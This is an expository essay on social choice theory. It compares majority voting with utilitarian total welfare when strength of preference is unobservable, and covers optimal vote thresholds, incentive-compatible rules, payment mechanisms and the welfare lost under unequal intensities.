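# Majority voting and total welfare when strength of preference cannot be observed

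## Why counting votes and adding up welfare can give different answers

Under simple majority rule, a proposal passes if more than half of the votes favour it. A utilitarian judges the same proposal by adding up everyone's gains and losses from it. In a yes/no decision, both methods compare the proposal with the status quo, but they can give opposite answers because a ballot records which option a person prefers, not how much that person has at stake. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, notes that political philosophers and legal scholars have written about the relationship between the two methods since the early 1800s.

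### The median and the mean

Suppose 51 people in a group of 100 mildly favour a proposal and would each gain 1 unit of well-being from it. The other 49 strongly oppose it and would each lose 5 units. The proposal wins the vote by 51 to 49, but it brings 51 units of gain and 245 units of loss, which leaves the group 194 units worse off.

Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, call a 51–49 case of this kind a "classic conundrum". With that split, voting and total welfare give different answers if the average opponent's preference is more than about 4% stronger than the average supporter's (51/49 is roughly 1.04). With a 90–10 split, the average opponent's preference has to be more than nine times as strong.

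A person's *utility difference* is how much they would gain (a positive number) or lose (a negative number) if the proposal replaced the status quo. *Intensity* is the size of that number, ignoring its sign. *Total welfare* is the sum of everyone's utility differences, and a utilitarian adopts the proposal when that sum is above zero. An *ordinal rule*, such as simple majority or a two-thirds requirement, uses only which option each person prefers. A *cardinal rule* also uses the intensities people report.

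The result of a simple majority vote depends on the sign of the median utility difference, which is whether the people in the middle gain or lose when all 100 are ranked from biggest loser to biggest winner. (This is exact when the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent. With an even number, ties complicate it slightly.) Total welfare has the same sign as the mean, because the mean is the total divided by the number of people. In the example, the median is +1 and the mean is −1.94. If the utility differences are distributed symmetrically, the median equals the mean and the two methods agree. They can disagree only when the distribution is lopsided, such as when there are many small gains and a few large losses.

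The same comparison works with averages. Let p be the share of people who support the proposal, G the average gain of a supporter and L the average loss of an opponent. The proposal raises total welfare if

pG > (1 − p)L.

A vote in which everyone takes part reveals p but not G or L. Krishna and Morgan conclude that majority rule under compulsory voting is not utilitarian, though voluntary turnout can change this, since people who care more are more likely to vote.

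Scholars dispute how often the median and the mean give different answers in practice. Manski quotes the social choice theorist Marcus Pivato, who in 2015 called agreement between them "a mild assumption", but is more cautious himself. He argues that without some restriction on how utilities are distributed, a vote count has no informative connection to total welfare. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) gave an earlier reason for caution in *The Structure of the Models*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They argued that an act of government normally does marked harm or marked good to at least one identifiable group, which then feels more strongly than the mass of voters and makes the distribution of utilities lopsided.

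### Why nobody can simply ask

The obvious remedy is to ask people for their utility differences and add up the answers. It fails for two separate reasons.

When a rule adds up the utilities people report, they gain by exaggerating. A supporter whose true utility difference is +1 loses nothing by reporting +100, and may tip the result. Every opponent has the same reason to report −100. If the rule caps reports at 100 in either direction, everyone with a preference reports the cap. The sum is then the number of supporters minus the number of opponents, multiplied by 100, so a rule meant to measure strength of preference only counts heads. Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, models elections in which candidates cannot observe intensity or take voters' word for it, so voters who care a great deal have to do something costly to show it.

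Even if everyone reported their preferences honestly, there would be no agreed unit for comparing one person's utility with another's. Robbins (1932) gave the classic statement of this sceptical view. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins added that a blood test would measure blood, not satisfaction. He concluded that comparisons between people rest on convention and belong to ethics, because economics cannot establish them scientifically. He was still quite willing to assume, for convenience, that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he thought that modern societies which assume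 otherwise are unstable.

The economist John Harsanyi defended comparing utility between people. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) opens with the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Anyone deciding which friend should have it will consider who would enjoy it most, and voters and officials reason the same way about public help. Harsanyi argued that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and on psychological characteristics that come from genes, education and experience, and that the psychological laws connecting these are the same for everybody. We know those laws poorly, so we will make significant errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he held that a judgement can be meaningful even if it can easily be mistaken. He conceded that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding whether admirers of a very esoteric form of abstract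 art really enjoy it or deceive themselves.

Harsanyi also argued that a utilitarian only needs to compare differences in utility, such as whether A's gain from the proposal is larger than B's loss. Adding up welfare doesn't require comparing utility levels, such as whether A is happier than B overall.

Choices between gambles can partly measure differences in strength of preference. If a person is indifferent between some outcome and a lottery with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst, that outcome gets the value 0.3 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. This method, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, produces a separate scale for each person, but it does not determine how many units on one person's scale equal one unit on another's. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all follow the axioms of expected utility,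 and society respects unanimous preferences, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but his theorem does not determine the weights. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add an objection going back to Amartya Sen that the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers are only one way to represent a person's preferences, and that the axioms do not establish that these numbers measure well-being.

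The sceptic seems right that the weights come from an ethical judgement, but this weakens the utilitarian's case less than it first appears to. The utilitarian can accept it too. Anyone who designs a voting rule has to make that judgement, since giving each person one vote is also a choice of weights.

### Giving everyone the same range

*Relative utilitarianism* puts every person's utilities on the same 0-to-1 scale before adding them. With only two options, each person's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0. The proposal's total is then the number of its supporters and the status quo's total is the number of its opponents, so adding up the rescaled utilities is the same as majority voting. In the example, the gain of 1 and the loss of 5 both become 1, and the proposal passes by 51 to 49.

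This gives majority rule a utilitarian interpretation, provided we stipulate that everyone has an equal stake in the decision. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, presents the sum of rescaled utilities as close to a generalisation of May's theorem, which derives majority rule for two options from a few fairness conditions. Her framework assumes no comparisons between people, but the resulting rule involves them. She attributes this mainly to anonymity, the requirement that swapping people's preferences must not change the result, because it rules out using different scales for different people.

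*Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) describes rescaling as a partial solution to strategic exaggeration. With two options the solution is complete, but only because rescaling removes all information about how strongly voters prefer one option to the other, which leaves them nothing to exaggerate.

Karni and Weymark openly defend the common scale as a value judgement that treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. This is attractive when the scale runs from the worst to the best outcome that could reasonably come up. When the scale covers only the two options on the ballot, it requires the much stronger assumption that this decision matters equally to everybody. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, hold that evidence about how strongly someone prefers one option to another has to come from comparing both with further alternatives.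 *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that they assume a set of alternatives that extends beyond the options of actual interest and is wide enough to contain each person's best and worst.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) retells an example from the economist David Pearce that shows how much total welfare depends on the range of outcomes the scale covers. Five children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five prefer x, and a scale that covers only x and y gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1. A wider scale could also include, for each of the first four children, a conceivable outcome in which that child is the one who dies. Death would then be the zero point for everyone, and losing one toy would count for perhaps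 a thousandth of the scale. With these illustrative numbers, x still totals 4, but y totals almost 5. Peitler and Schlag derive both ways of rescaling from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for combining preferences, so formal argument alone does not settle which range to use.

Peitler and Schlag's pricing example is closer to ordinary policy. A seller charges students $20 and adults $35. If separate prices were banned, it would charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, would rise from $61,250 to $80,000 for adults and fall from $10,000 to $2,500 for students, so the ban would raise the dollar total. Peitler and Schlag rescale each group's surplus using the range of prices the seller might charge, from cost upwards. On that scale, adults move from 0.25 to about 0.33 and students from 0.25 to about 0.06, and the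 total favours the ban only if students make up less than roughly 29% of the population. Adults could win a simple majority vote with any share above 50%. If they make up 60% of the population, the vote and the dollar total both favour the ban, while the rescaled total opposes it.

### The intensity problem in democratic theory

Political scientists call this conflict the *intensity problem*, and the usual starting point is Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Dahl thought that probably no one would advocate majority rule in every situation, including those where a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. But he concluded, according to the reading notes on adambrown.info, that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin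 with two couples choosing how to spend an evening. Three of the four hardly mind, while a tired Mr. Smith cares enormously about staying in to chat. Kendall and Carey reject the view that intense preferences should win just because they are intense, even though it seems natural to let him have his way. Their concern is with stability and keeping people's cooperation. Buchanan and Tullock argue that it is not credible in general to assume equally intense preferences, which would make the problem disappear. Under that assumption, if 100 voters would each give up their preference for $100, a 51–49 majority brings $5,100 of benefits against $4,900 of losses, and a rule requiring 53% would forgo the $200 surplus. Their extreme counterexample is a vote on whether to execute one of the voters. As a remedy, they look to vote trading, where people give up votes on issues they care little about in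 return for support on those they care about more.

### Judging a rule and judging a decision

Much of the disagreement about majority rule comes from confusing two assessments. People can assess a single decision after everyone's preferences are in place, or they can assess a rule before anyone knows what the preferences will be. Buchanan and Tullock call these the operational and constitutional stages.

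Majority rule can maximize expected welfare and still produce a decision that lowers actual welfare. Suppose each member of a committee of three is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal. Whichever side a member is on, the member's intensity is 1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so the average intensity is 1.9. If two mild supporters outvote one intense opponent, total welfare falls by 8, because the supporters gain 2 and the opponent loses 10. But someone who knows only that the vote was 2 to 1 should expect a gain of 3.8 and a loss of 1.9, so passing the proposal is the best choice given that information. The Rae–Taylor theorem gives conditions under which simple majority is the best rule when judged by expected welfare.

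Self-interested members can also have reason to accept that standard. Pivato notes that if everyone's preferences come from the same probability distribution, the rule with the highest expected total welfare is also the one each person would choose before learning which side they are on. Buchanan and Tullock set out what this requires in a real constitution. Each person must expect many such votes, so that wins and losses cancel, and must not expect to be in the minority more often than average. The most demanding requirement is some way to tell ordinary issues from those on which one group has far more at stake.

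## Setting the vote threshold from average gains and losses

Someone choosing a voting rule in advance cannot know how strongly each member will feel about each future proposal, but they may have a reasonable idea of how much supporters and opponents usually have at stake. In the simplest setting, that is enough to find the best threshold.

### The Rae–Taylor theorem

Political theorists had mostly compared three rules for a committee: unanimity, simple majority, and letting any one member act alone. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, pointed out that a committee of n members has n possible rules, one for each minimum number of votes. He judged them by how often a member should expect to lose, either because the committee rejects a proposal she supports or because it adopts one she opposes. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*,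 proved that a member should expect to lose least often under simple majority.

Rae assumed that each member is equally likely to support or oppose a future proposal, and that members' preferences are *independent*, so knowing one member's preference doesn't help predict another's. He also assumed that every issue matters equally to everyone, leaving out intensity because he thought the problem was theoretically intractable.

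Suppose k of the n members support a proposal. If it passes, k members get their way, and if it fails, n − k do, so more members get their way when the larger side wins. Under simple majority the larger side always wins, while a higher or lower threshold sometimes lets the smaller side win. If there is a tie, half the members get their way whatever the outcome. A typical member's chance of getting her way equals the average share of members who get theirs, so simple majority maximizes that chance.

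If each of the k supporters gains 1 and each of the n − k opponents loses 1, passing the proposal changes total welfare by k − (n − k), or 2k − n. This is positive exactly when k is more than half of n.

If the members of a five-person committee vote independently, each gets her way 11 times out of 16 under simple majority, 10 out of 16 when four votes are required, and 8.5 out of 16 under unanimity. Rae noticed that members could do better by coordinating their votes. If three of the five agree to settle every question among themselves by majority and then vote together, each of the three gets her way 12 times out of 16, while the other two get their way less often.

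The welfare result depends much more on the assumption of equal intensity than on independence. The argument compares the two sides at each split of the vote, so the likelihood of each split doesn't matter. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, note that the result holds for any pattern of correlation, as long as +1 and −1 are the only possible utility differences.

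Rae also discussed what he called *positional preferences*. For instance, a conservative might mind an unwanted change more than an unwanted continuation of the status quo. Schmitz and Tröger report that when the stakes on the two sides differ in this way, simple majority may no longer be the best rule, and any qualified majority might be best instead.

### The threshold when stakes are unequal

As before, G is a supporter's average gain and L is an opponent's average loss. Suppose that members' utility differences are independent and, before anyone knows the proposal, all follow the same probability distribution.

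If k of the n members vote in favour, the designer should expect each supporter to gain G. The other votes don't change that estimate, because the members are independent. Each of the n − k opponents should likewise expect to lose L. The expected change in total welfare is

kG − (n − k)L,

and the proposal should pass when this is positive, which means when

k > nL/(G + L).

Malyshev (2019), in *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment*, gives a short proof that no threshold does better than L/(G + L). He writes a rule's expected benefit as a sum with one term for each number of supporters at which the proposal passes. Each term is the probability of getting that number of supporters multiplied by the expected welfare from passing the proposal with that support. The threshold L/(G + L) includes every positive term and excludes every negative one, so changing it can only add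 negative terms or drop positive ones.

For a committee of seven, the formula gives these results:

| Average loss compared with average gain | nL/(G + L) | Votes needed | Expected welfare if it passed with one vote fewer | Expected welfare at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = G/2 | 2.33 | 3 | −0.5G | +1G |
| L = G | 3.50 | 4 | −1G | +1G |
| L = 2G | 4.67 | 5 | −2G | +1G |
| L = 3G | 5.25 | 6 | −1G | +3G |
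| L = 9G | 6.30 | 7 | −3G | +7G |

When L = 2G, for example, four supporters together expect to gain 4G while three opponents expect to lose 6G, so four votes are not enough. With five votes, the expected gain is 5G and the expected loss is 4G. When supporters have twice as much at stake as opponents, three members should be able to carry a proposal against the other four.

For given values of G and L, the threshold does not depend on how popular proposals usually are, so a committee whose members support 90% of proposals should use the same threshold as one whose members support 30%. The usual level of support helps to predict the count, but it is not needed once the votes have been counted.

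We can also use the formula to infer the stakes at which an existing rule would be best. A two-thirds requirement suits a group whose opponents lose about twice as much as its supporters gain, and a three-quarters requirement suits a ratio of three to one. Unanimity among n members is best only if L is at least (n − 1) times G, which is six times for a committee of seven and 26 times for a body of 27. Requiring unanimity in a large body therefore makes sense only if losses are far larger than gains or if there is some reason for the rule other than expected welfare.

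### Why asking for intensities does not help

The formula uses only averages, although each member knows how much she has at stake. Under a cardinal rule, members could report this. To get honest reports, the rule has to be *incentive-compatible*, which means that no member gains by misreporting when the others report truthfully. Schmitz and Tröger show that, without payments, this requirement removes any benefit from collecting the reports when members are independent.

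The argument rests on a lemma about a member's average influence, which is how her report affects the proposal's chance of passing, averaged over everything the others might report. Suppose the proposal has a 70% chance of passing if she reports a gain of 10 and a 60% chance if she reports a gain of 1. A member whose true gain is 1 also wants the proposal to pass, so she will report 10. Members with either gain will report honestly only if both reports give the proposal the same chance of passing.

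This applies to every pair of reports on the supporting side. Opponents want the lowest chance available, so all of their reports must lead to the same chance too. An incentive-compatible rule therefore has just two numbers for each member: the chance c⁺ that the proposal passes if she reports any gain, and the chance c⁻ that it passes if she reports any loss. In addition, c⁺ must be at least as large as c⁻, or supporters would do better by posing as opponents. (The lemma requires independence because, with correlated preferences, members with different intensities can have different beliefs about how the others will report.)

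Reported intensities can still affect individual decisions. In one of Schmitz and Tröger's examples, two members each have a utility difference of −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely. The proposal passes if both members gain, goes to a coin flip if their reports add up to zero, and fails otherwise. Reports of +1 and −1 lead to a coin flip, while +2 and −1 lead to rejection. Neither member has a reason to lie, because a supporter faces a 5/8 chance that the proposal passes whether she reports 1 or 2, and an opponent faces a 1/8 chance whether she reports −1 or −2.

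Even with the extra information, this rule yields an expected total welfare of 0.75, the same as a vote in which the proposal passes if both members support it and a coin flip settles disagreements. Someone who could see the true utility differences would achieve 0.875 by also passing the proposal whenever one member gains 2 and the other loses 1.

The reason is that a member's expected utility depends only on the two averages. If p is the probability that she supports a proposal, her expected utility is

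pc⁺G − (1 − p)c⁻L.

Two rules with the same c⁺ and c⁻ for every member give the same expected welfare, however differently they treat intensities in particular cases.

Schmitz and Tröger use this in Proposition 2 to show that simple majority is the best anonymous, incentive-compatible rule when the members are independent and alike in advance and the two options are symmetric, meaning that a gain of any given size is as likely as a loss of the same size. Then p is one half and G equals L, so a member's expected utility is (c⁺ − c⁻)G/2, and the best rule is the one that maximizes c⁺ − c⁻.

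A committee of seven shows how to find the threshold. Suppose the designer raises the chance that a proposal passes when exactly four members support it. This affects a supporter when exactly three of the other six also support the proposal, which has probability 20/64, and an opponent when exactly four of the other six support it, which has probability 15/64. The change raises c⁺ by more than c⁻, so the designer should let four votes carry the proposal. With exactly three supporters, the probabilities are 15/64 and 20/64, so the proposal should fail. When exactly k of n members support the proposal, the two probabilities are in the ratio k to n − k, so it should pass if more than half the members support it and fail if fewer than half do.

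Schmitz and Tröger also show that even after learning her own utility difference, every member does at least as well under simple majority as under any other anonymous, incentive-compatible rule that treats the two options alike. A supporter's expected utility is her own gain multiplied by c⁺, so someone who gains 100 and someone who gains 1 both want c⁺ to be as large as possible.

Symmetry between the options is a strong assumption when one of them is the status quo. Proposition 1 of *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) drops it, while keeping members independent and alike in advance. The argument starts with any anonymous, incentive-compatible rule that uses intensities and constructs a second rule that depends only on the number of supporters. For each number of supporters, the second rule passes the proposal with the average chance that it passes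 under the first. Both rules have the same c⁺ and c⁻, so they produce the same expected welfare.

Every cardinal rule of this kind therefore has an ordinal equivalent, so the designer only needs to find the best ordinal rule. That rule uses the threshold from the previous formula, the smallest whole number k above nL/(G + L). If nL/(G + L) is a whole number, passing and rejecting are equally good when exactly that many voters vote yes. Otherwise, the best rule is unique.

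Azrieli and colleagues add that requiring anonymity does not lower the expected welfare a rule can achieve here, because if a rule gives members different roles, assigning those roles at random produces an anonymous rule with the same expected welfare. They also prove that the equivalence can fail with three or more members who are known in advance to differ in their stakes.

The best available rule can still fall short of what someone with full information could achieve. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) study rules without payments, with any number of options and almost any pattern of correlation. They call a rule efficient if no other rule would raise one member's expected utility without lowering another's. The only efficient rules that are also incentive-compatible are dictatorships, where one member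 always gets her favourite option. Under any other efficient rule, at least one member has a reason to exaggerate.

A dictatorship is efficient only in the sense that any change would hurt the dictator. It gives no weight to anyone else's welfare, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer it to a well-chosen vote threshold.

### Letting members pay

Payments could make exaggeration expensive. The standard example is the *pivotal mechanism*, one of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment schemes. Each member reports the proposal's value to her in money, and the proposal passes if the reports add up to more than zero. A member whose report changes the decision pays the net loss she causes the others. Honest reporting is then each member's best choice whatever anyone else does, a property called *strategy-proofness*.

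The difficulty is what to do with the money. Suppose one member gains $3 from a proposal and the other loses $1. The proposal passes, creating $2 of value, but the first member pays $1, which leaves the group. If the first member gains only $1.20, the proposal creates $0.20 of value and the group still loses the $1 payment, so the two members end up $0.80 worse off than under the status quo.

Economists often ignore this loss because someone receives the money. In *Why voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner (2018) count it because members who choose a decision rule for themselves will care about what they have to pay. They compare strategy-proof, anonymous schemes that never need outside money and that members are willing to take part in.

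They first prove that such a scheme can never return money to its members. A member's refund cannot depend on her own report, or she would have a reason to change it. But whatever the others report, she could make a report at which nobody's report changes the decision and nobody pays. Any refund would then need outside money. Refunds cannot be negative either, because a member with nothing at stake would refuse to take part. All refunds must therefore be zero, and any scheme that responds to intensity loses money.

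Whether better decisions are worth the lost money depends on the distribution of utility differences. Drexl and Kleiner's main theorem covers *regular* distributions, which have increasing hazard rates. For gains, this means that the density of people who gain exactly x, divided by the share who gain at least x, must not fall as x increases. A matching condition applies to losses. Roughly, this rules out a long tail in which a few people have far more at stake than everyone else on their side. Uniform, exponential and truncated normal distributions all meet the condition.

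For regular distributions, the best scheme in this class is a qualified majority vote without payments. The threshold is the same as before, nL/(G + L), rounded up.

Suppose everyone else's reports are fixed and the proposal passes only if one member's gain exceeds a positive cutoff. Raising the cutoff slightly can prevent harmful proposals from passing, and this benefit is proportional to the number of people right at the cutoff. It also raises the payment of everyone above the cutoff, because the payment equals the cutoff. With an increasing hazard rate, the benefit grows relative to the extra payments as the cutoff rises, so if the first increase is worthwhile, the designer should raise the cutoff to the largest possible gain. Otherwise, the cutoff should be zero. In both cases, the size of the member's gain no longer affects the decision.

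Drexl and Kleiner give an example with two members whose utility differences are uniform between −3 and 3. Expected total welfare would be 1 with perfect information, and it is 0.75 when both members must agree. The pivotal mechanism always produces the right decision, but leaves the members with 0.5 after payments.

This is a strong result for small groups with moderate stakes, and it allows opponents to lose much more on average than supporters gain. It has several limits:

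- With independent members and decreasing hazard rates, the pivotal mechanism is the best scheme in the class. Here a few members on one side have enormous stakes, and it is worth losing some money to find out who they are.
- Random or non-anonymous schemes can beat voting. With four members and the same uniform distribution, the best vote yields 36/32. If three members use the pivotal mechanism while the fourth has no say but collects their payments, welfare rises to 39/32. Choosing the fourth member at random makes this fair in advance, though not necessarily afterwards.
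- The result requires honesty to be best whatever the others do. If honesty only has to be best when the others are honest too, a scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet achieves the full-information result and keeps all the money in the group.

Voting can also work poorly when the designer does not know which distribution applies. Suppose half of all proposals bring supporters a gain of 1 and opponents a loss of 4, while the other half bring gains of 4 and losses of 1. If both kinds attract the same level of support, the committee cannot tell from the vote count which kind it is facing, so no single threshold suits both. Drexl and Kleiner prove that in a large enough group, the pivotal mechanism then does better than every threshold. If only the number of supporters is uncertain, and G and L stay the same, voting remains best for regular distributions.

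The theorem concerns a choice made before members know their preferences. Once they know them, a majority will always be at least as happy with simple majority as with any other scheme in Drexl and Kleiner's class, including a better-chosen qualified majority. This is because most members get their way under simple majority and pay nothing. A group that expects to need a higher threshold should therefore adopt it before the first contested proposal.

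### Estimating the ratio from past decisions

Vote records show how many members supported each past proposal, but to estimate G and L, the designer also needs a measure of what the members on each side gained or lost. Money or hours of work will do for some decisions, but a survey may be the only option for others.

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) asked 647 Californians, recruited online, how they would vote on four propositions then being prepared for the state ballot. Each respondent also divided 100 points among the four propositions according to how important each was. Averaging the points separately for a proposition's supporters and opponents gives rough values of G and L.

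Their immigration proposition shows how hard it can be to estimate a ratio close to one. It would have required state police to check immigration status after an infraction and to report undocumented immigrants. Casella and Sanchez randomly divided the respondents into two groups. In the first, the proposition lost by 129 to 125, but its supporters gave it more points in total than its opponents did, so L was slightly below G. In the second, it lost by 136 to 130, and its opponents gave it more points in total. Casella and Sanchez attribute the difference to small sampling noise.

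Point budgets, like the common scale in relative utilitarianism, also give everyone the same total, however much each person cares. Casella and Sanchez did not reward honest answers. They considered a bonus based on the points respondents put on winning causes, but this would have encouraged people to put their points on the least contentious issues. If members know that a survey will set a future threshold, those who usually prefer the status quo have a reason to overstate their losses.

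The formula uses the average loss divided by the average gain across past decisions, which can be very different from the average of the individual ratios. In the earlier example with two kinds of proposal, L/G is 4 for one kind and 0.25 for the other. The average ratio is about 2.1, which would give a threshold of 68%. But the average gain and the average loss are both 2.5, so the right single threshold is 50%. If the designer can tell the two kinds apart in advance, perhaps because one consists of changes to the group's constitution, separate thresholds of 80% and 20% are better.

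A group usually learns how a proposal affects people only if it adopts the proposal. When members' preferences are independent, relying on adopted proposals does not bias the estimates of average gains and losses, because a supporter's expected gain is the same whether few or many others agree with her. But if opponents in small minorities lose much more per person than opponents in close votes, members' preferences are probably correlated, and a threshold based on overall averages may be wrong.

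Malyshev is optimistic that groups can estimate the threshold in practice, and suggests a less direct method. The designer identifies the type of distribution that utility differences follow, estimates their mean and standard deviation, and uses these to calculate G and L. The result depends considerably on the type of distribution. If the mean is 0.3 standard deviations below zero, Malyshev's formulas give a threshold of about 59% for a uniform distribution, 57% for a normal distribution and 53% for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. For one of his long-tailed Pareto distributions, the threshold is about 51%. Measuring G and L directly avoids having to identify the distribution.

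His results also show that the best threshold can fall when proposals get worse on average. With the same Pareto distribution, lowering the mean from zero to 0.1 standard deviations below zero reduces the best threshold slightly, to just under one half. Some members with small gains become opponents, so those who still support the proposal have larger gains on average. G rises by more than L, which lowers the threshold because it depends only on their ratio.

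In a small group, a rough estimate of L/G is often good enough. For seven members, five votes is the best requirement whenever L/G is between about 1.33 and 2.5. For 100 members, 67 votes is the best requirement only when L/G is between about 1.94 and 2.03, but an error of a vote or two reduces expected welfare only slightly, because a proposal that gets close to the correct number of votes has an expected welfare near zero.

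Larger errors in estimating gains and losses can substantially reduce total welfare. Suppose supporters gain G on average, opponents lose 2G on average, and each of seven members is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal. The correct rule requires five votes and produces an expected total gain of 0.44G per proposal. If the designer overestimates the losses and requires six votes, the gain falls to 0.27G. If the designer assumes equal stakes and requires four, the committee loses an average of 0.11G per proposal, which is worse than rejecting every proposal.

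Malyshev calls this kind of outcome a "pit of losses". With 21 members, a normal distribution and simple majority, it occurs when the mean utility difference is between about 0.27 and 0.85 standard deviations below zero. Proposals worse than this hardly ever win a majority, so they do little damage. The losses come mainly from proposals that are moderately bad on average but still pass fairly often.

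## How much welfare majority voting loses, and when linked preferences make it worse

Even the best threshold sometimes leads to the wrong decision because it depends only on average intensities. The loss in total welfare depends on how unequal intensities are and on whether one member's utility difference helps predict another's.

### A committee of three

Suppose three members vote on a proposal. Each is equally likely to gain or lose from it, and equally likely to have an intensity of 1 or 9, independently of the other members. Supporters and opponents have the same average intensity, so no threshold does better than simple majority.

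Each member has four possible utility differences, which makes 64 equally likely combinations. Every combination has a mirror image in which all the gains become losses and all the losses become gains, so there are really only 32 cases to check. Simple majority picks the worse option in three of them:

- A gains 9, while B and C lose 1 each.
- B gains 9, while A and C lose 1 each.
- C gains 9, while A and B lose 1 each.

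In each case the committee rejects a proposal that would have raised total welfare by 7. In the mirror-image cases, it adopts a proposal that lowers total welfare by 7. Every other 2–1 vote produces the outcome with higher total welfare, because either the loser has an intensity of only 1 or at least one winner has an intensity of 9.

The committee therefore makes a mistake in about 9% of its decisions. If it tossed a coin, the expected change in total welfare would be zero, since proposals here are as likely to do harm as good. Someone who could see every utility difference would achieve an average gain of 4.41 per proposal. Simple majority voting achieves 3.75, or 85% of that.

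### Larger groups

The same comparison has a simple answer in a large group. Let u be one member's utility difference, with finite variance and a distribution symmetric around zero, and suppose that members are independent. A utilitarian decision depends on S, the sum of everyone's utility differences. A simple majority decision depends on V, the number of supporters minus the number of opponents, which is the sum of the signs of those differences. The welfare lost under majority voting therefore depends on how closely V tracks S.

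The correlation between u and its own sign is

r = E|u| / √E[u²],

which is the average intensity divided by the root-mean-square intensity. It equals 1 if everyone has the same intensity, and falls as intensities become more unequal. Because the members are independent, r is also the correlation between S and V. By the central limit theorem, S and V, each divided by its standard deviation, approach a pair of standard normal variables with correlation r.

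Two results follow:

- **Share of the attainable gain.** If the standardised vote margin is v, the expected standardised value of S is rv. Following the vote therefore yields r times the average size of a standard normal variable. Someone who could see S would get the full average size, so simple majority captures a share r of the attainable gain over a coin toss.
- **Frequency of agreement.** The standardised S equals rv + √(1 − r²)z, where z is a standard normal variable independent of v. Plotted on a plane, the pair (v, z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. S and V have opposite signs only if that direction falls in one of two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). They therefore disagree with probability arccos(r)/π and agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

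Kikuchi (2022), in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, proves both formulas for a closely related problem, in which groups such as states vote in a committee and a group's internal vote margin corresponds to u. His more general formulas reduce to these when all groups have the same size and weight. He assumes bounded margins, but a finite variance is enough for the central limit theorem when members are identically distributed.

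| Intensities | Share of attainable gain (r) | Decisions that agree with total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | 1.00 | 100% |
| Uniform between zero and a maximum | 0.87 | 83% |
| Normal utility differences | 0.80 | 79% |
| 1 or 9 with equal chance | 0.78 | 79% |
| Exponential | 0.71 | 75% |
| Lognormal, log-spread 1 | 0.61 | 71% |
| Lognormal, log-spread 2 | 0.14 | 54% |

The log-spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of intensity. With a log-spread of 1, about two-thirds of members have an intensity between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. With a log-spread of 2, about two-thirds fall between 0.14 and 7.4 times the median, and the vote is only slightly better than a coin toss.

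The last row of the table describes an extremely large group. The variance in this case comes mostly from members with enormous stakes, who are so rare that a group of a hundred usually has none. A group of that size would lose less than the table shows, though still a great deal.

When preference intensities are moderately unequal, the welfare losses are smaller than one might expect from the error rates. If intensities are uniformly distributed, majority voting picks the worse option 17% of the time but loses only 13% of the attainable gain, because most mistakes happen when the two options are nearly equal in total welfare.

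Weber's *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978) calls the share r the "effectiveness" of a voting system. It is the improvement from electing the system's winner instead of a randomly chosen candidate, as a share of the largest possible improvement. *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*, by the GitHub user endolith, transcribes his result that every system for two candidates is 81.65% effective. Weber assumes that voters value each candidate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The difference between two such values has a triangular distribution, for which r is √(2/3), or 0.8165.

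Research on presidential elections provides a check on the table's second column of percentages. In an *election inversion*, a candidate wins the most votes nationally but loses because the other candidate wins more districts. Each district resembles a committee member, who casts one vote regardless of the margin behind it. De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues (2018) report in *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion* that with many equal-sized, independent districts, inversions occur 16.7% of the time if district margins are uniform and about 20.6% if they are normal. These are the disagreement rates in the table. With only three districts, the rates are 12.5% and 16.2%, so a small committee avoids only some of the loss.

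### When a large group gets it right

The table covers proposals whose average utility difference is zero, which is the hardest case for a vote. When the average is clearly positive or negative, majority voting in a large group often does much better. For example, if utility differences are normally distributed with a mean one-tenth of a standard deviation above zero, then in a group of 10,000 the expected total is ten of its own standard deviations above zero, and the supporters' expected lead is eight of its own. The proposal therefore almost always wins the vote and raises total welfare.

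Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, sets out when this kind of agreement holds. He calls a set of utility differences "reasonable" if its mean and median have the same sign. Manski calls such a set *concordant*, the term used in the published version of Pivato's article.

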